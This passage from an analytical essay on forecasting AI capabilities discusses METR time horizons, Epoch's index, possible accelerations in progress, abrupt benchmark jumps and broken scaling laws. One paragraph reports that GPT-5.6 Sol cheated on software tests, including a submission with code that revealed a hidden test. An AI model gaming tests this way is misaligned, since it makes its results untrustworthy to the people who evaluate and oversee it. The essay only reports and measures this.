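METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon is 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to set an upper limit. Even the lower end is above the 3.2 hours forecast from the old trend, so that trend was probably too slow, but the forecast could have been too low by a factor of anywhere from less than two to about twenty.

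Forecasting from a later date didn't help much. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that her January forecast of software task length already looked too low by March. In January, the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. Even if growth from there only matched the old rate, the time horizon would reach 36 hours by the end of December, close to her 40-hour threshold.

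*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these results depend on the estimates of how long each task takes a human. METR treats these times as exactly known, although some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. Systematic errors in the times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate or the log error of a forecast that starts from one of those horizons. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

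By mid-2026 the test had too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. Estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. In one example of cheating from METR (2026), a model's submission contained code to reveal a hidden test. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to late June gives about 19 hours if the figure doubles every 207 days and about 36 hours if it doubles every 89 days. The range of estimates includes both, so it is too wide to distinguish the slow trend from the fast one.

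METR updated its time horizon plot in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

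### Forecasting Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so harder tests can take over when models reach the top of easier ones. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI puts recent growth in the best score at about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra followed 392 days later, so the forecast is

150 + 15 × 392/365 = 166

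Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra lists an index score of 167. A log error would be meaningless because the index's zero point is arbitrary, but the forecast's timing was off by only about three weeks.

This looks far better than the METR forecast, but the two used different kinds of slope. Epoch's 15 points a year is the growth rate after April 2024, when Epoch estimates that progress sped up by 90 percent. The METR forecast used the average since 2019. The next table applies both kinds of slope to each measure. A negative timing error means the models reached the level earlier than forecast.

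| Measure | Older slope | Timing error | Recent slope | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon, 12 hours | Doubling in 207 days | −13 months | Doubling in 89 days | +1 month |
| Epoch index, 167 points | 7.9 points a year | −13 months | 15 points a year | −3 weeks |

Both forecasts are thirteen months late with the older slopes and within about a month with the recent ones. The index was no steadier than the time horizon in this comparison, and accuracy depended on whether the forecaster accepted that progress had sped up. The close match in months is partly luck, and the two measures cover many of the same models, so they count as little more than one case.

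Epoch's recent slope also relies partly on hindsight, because it includes data up to December 2025, four months into the forecast period. Average growth between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 was about 10 points a year, which would have given a forecast of 161, six points too low or seven months late. Starting from a single model also makes the forecast sensitive to that model's score. If GPT-5 had scored two points higher or lower, the forecast using Epoch's slope would have moved by two points, more than twice its actual error.

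### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ziegler and colleagues had already noted that the time horizon might have grown faster in 2024. The rounded horizons in Lee's article show how the pace changed.

| Models | Time between releases | Growth in horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 21 months | 4 to 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 8 months | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 3.7 months |
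| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 months | 3 to 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The pace changed around the time of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct solutions, and this works best when a computer can check the answer. That would explain why progress continued on METR's checkable tasks while models remained weaker at judgement.

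The dates fit only loosely, because OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, five months after the break that Epoch estimated. Estimated break dates are usually imprecise, so reasoning models could still be the cause. But other things changed during the same period, including how much developers spent on training, and a trend line cannot separate their effects from those of reasoning models.

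There may also have been no break. An analyst who tries every possible date will usually find one where the slope seems to change, even in a steady series if it is noisy enough, so a test for a break has to account for how many dates were tried. The fast doubling times depend heavily on the newest models, whose horizons METR measures least precisely. Lee concluded in April 2026 that the most recent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

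METR also found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This is weaker evidence against a break than it may seem, because a hyperbola speeds up continuously, and METR's published comparison did not include two exponentials joined at a change in slope.

A different objection is that equal percentage gains in the time horizon may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 fell in the easy range, so this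 objection makes the later growth more impressive and strengthens the case for a break.

A speed-up at some point in 2024 seems more likely than not, because two measures built in different ways show one and both forecasts that ignored it were too low. The size of the speed-up is less certain.

### A possible second break

Progress may have sped up again in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* summarises an investigation of AI development at Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI.

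In the public record, by contrast, Epoch's index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, almost the same rate as before. The two findings can both be right, because METR looked only at Anthropic's models and included unreleased ones.

Scores from unreleased models are needed to tell whether AI capability jumped once or began improving at a faster rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably infer a single jump in level at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The later internal models scored too high for this explanation, which suggests a change in slope. Outside forecasters could not see those scores until METR's report, so they could not have told the two kinds of break apart using public scores.

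The comparison needs consistent dates. Developers finish training a model some time before they release it. If an analyst dates older models by their release and newer ones by the end of training, the newer ones will be placed too early relative to the older ones, and progress will seem to accelerate even if its rate is constant.

### Benchmarks that moved abruptly

Scores on a single benchmark can change much faster than an index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, in its revised version, gives the best AI score at the benchmark's release in March 2026 as 0.50 percent. The foundation later reported scores of 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Epoch's index would normally rise by six or seven points between March and September.

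Part of the abruptness comes from the S-shape of percentage scores. In log-odds, the record rose from −5.29 to −0.84 by July and to 0.52 by September, roughly one unit a month in both periods. Someone who knew that rate in July could have made a good forecast for September, but nobody could have known it in March. The rate was also about eight times the average on MATH between 2021 and 2024, so the S-shape does not explain why progress was so fast.

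The testing software matters even more here. ARC Prize tests every developer's models with the same standard software, and Astra scored 62.7 percent with it. On the same day, ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9 percent with software that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of earlier steps. The difference is 6.4 in log-odds, more than the record had gained since March.

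FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, followed a similar course. The best score was about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Between the two scores, Epoch corrected errors across FrontierMath and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the scores come from different sets. Errors in two or three problems would have changed the first score considerably, but they could not explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points.

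We should expect abrupt rises like these because of how people build benchmarks. Designers choose problems that current models fail, so scores start near zero, and developers then have a reason to work on those problems. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. An index averages tests whose scores rise at different times, so gains specific to one test partly average out. But averaging doesn't smooth out a jump from a method that raises scores on most tests at once, as reasoning models may have done.

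Under the ten-year rule, a new benchmark is usually break-prone. Epoch's index of many benchmarks is only slightly better, because its series is also short, but its forecasts were still useful a year ahead. ARC-AGI-3 had no trend to extend at launch because it had only one round of scores, which were near zero.

### Progress on real research tasks

A forecast of test results may not apply to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help.

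| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's measure. If the log-odds of success fall by the same amount with every doubling of task length, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's recent rate but faster than its earlier one. The October horizon is less than a fifth of the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February. The models and tasks differ, but test results seem to exaggerate the length of task that agents can handle at work more than they exaggerate the rate of improvement.

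The conclusion changes at 80 percent reliability, where the same calculation puts the horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it hardly grew. Both figures lie far outside the range of the reported tasks and could easily be wrong. But they agree with Naam's finding in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. On METR's own tasks, the 50 and 80 percent horizons have followed very similar trends. A forecaster who extended METR's line could therefore predict the benchmark correctly but overestimate progress on useful work.

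### Extrapolating from training compute

Instead of extending a score over time, a forecaster can relate it to training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The error rate often falls roughly as a power of compute:

error = b × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, and b and α are constants estimated from existing models. This equation is a scaling law, which forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends and scaling laws among the few inputs to AI forecasts that carry real predictive information. An analyst can test a scaling law by fitting it to smaller models and checking its forecast for a larger one. Forecasting capability for a particular date also requires a forecast of how much compute developers will use by then.

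Public data barely allow such a test for the leading models, because few systems in Costa's audit had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. The ones that did were all closed, so the test could not cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Training compute also omits some causes of progress. A reasoning model uses extra computing power while it answers, which its training total doesn't include. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it found at Anthropic. If so, a forecaster who knew Anthropic's future training compute exactly, and used a scaling law fitted to its models before October 2025, would still have missed the acceleration.

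Some researchers handle changes in slope with a broken scaling law, which joins two or more power laws smoothly. With one break, it can take the form

error = b × C^(−α) × [1 + (C/d)^(1/f)]^(−βf)

The break occurs around compute d. The error falls with exponent α well below d, where the bracket is almost exactly 1, and with exponent α + β well above d. The constant f sets how gradual the change is.

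An invented example shows the limits of this approach. Let b = 0.8, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, with a fairly sharp break (f = 0.25) at 10,000 times the compute of the smallest model.

| Compute, relative to smallest model | Error with no break | Error with break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| 10,000 | 31.8% | 30.8% |
| 100,000 | 25.3% | 16.0% |
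| 1,000,000 | 20.1% | 8.0% |

A forecaster whose largest model is at 1,000 sees identical figures in both columns. The values of d and β have almost no effect on the data up to that point, so no fitting procedure can recover them, and the forecast for 1,000,000 will be too high by a factor of 2.5. Once models reach 100,000, the formula can fit the bend well and may forecast the next stretch accurately if no second break follows.

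A gradual break gives more warning. With f = 2, the error at 1,000 would already be about 10 percent below the straight line. Forecasters might not notice this in noisy data, because a few better-trained models could produce the same pattern. The formula also assumes that the break depends on compute. AlexNet and o1 brought new designs and training methods, and a forecaster could not have estimated when someone would introduce them from the scores of earlier systems alone.
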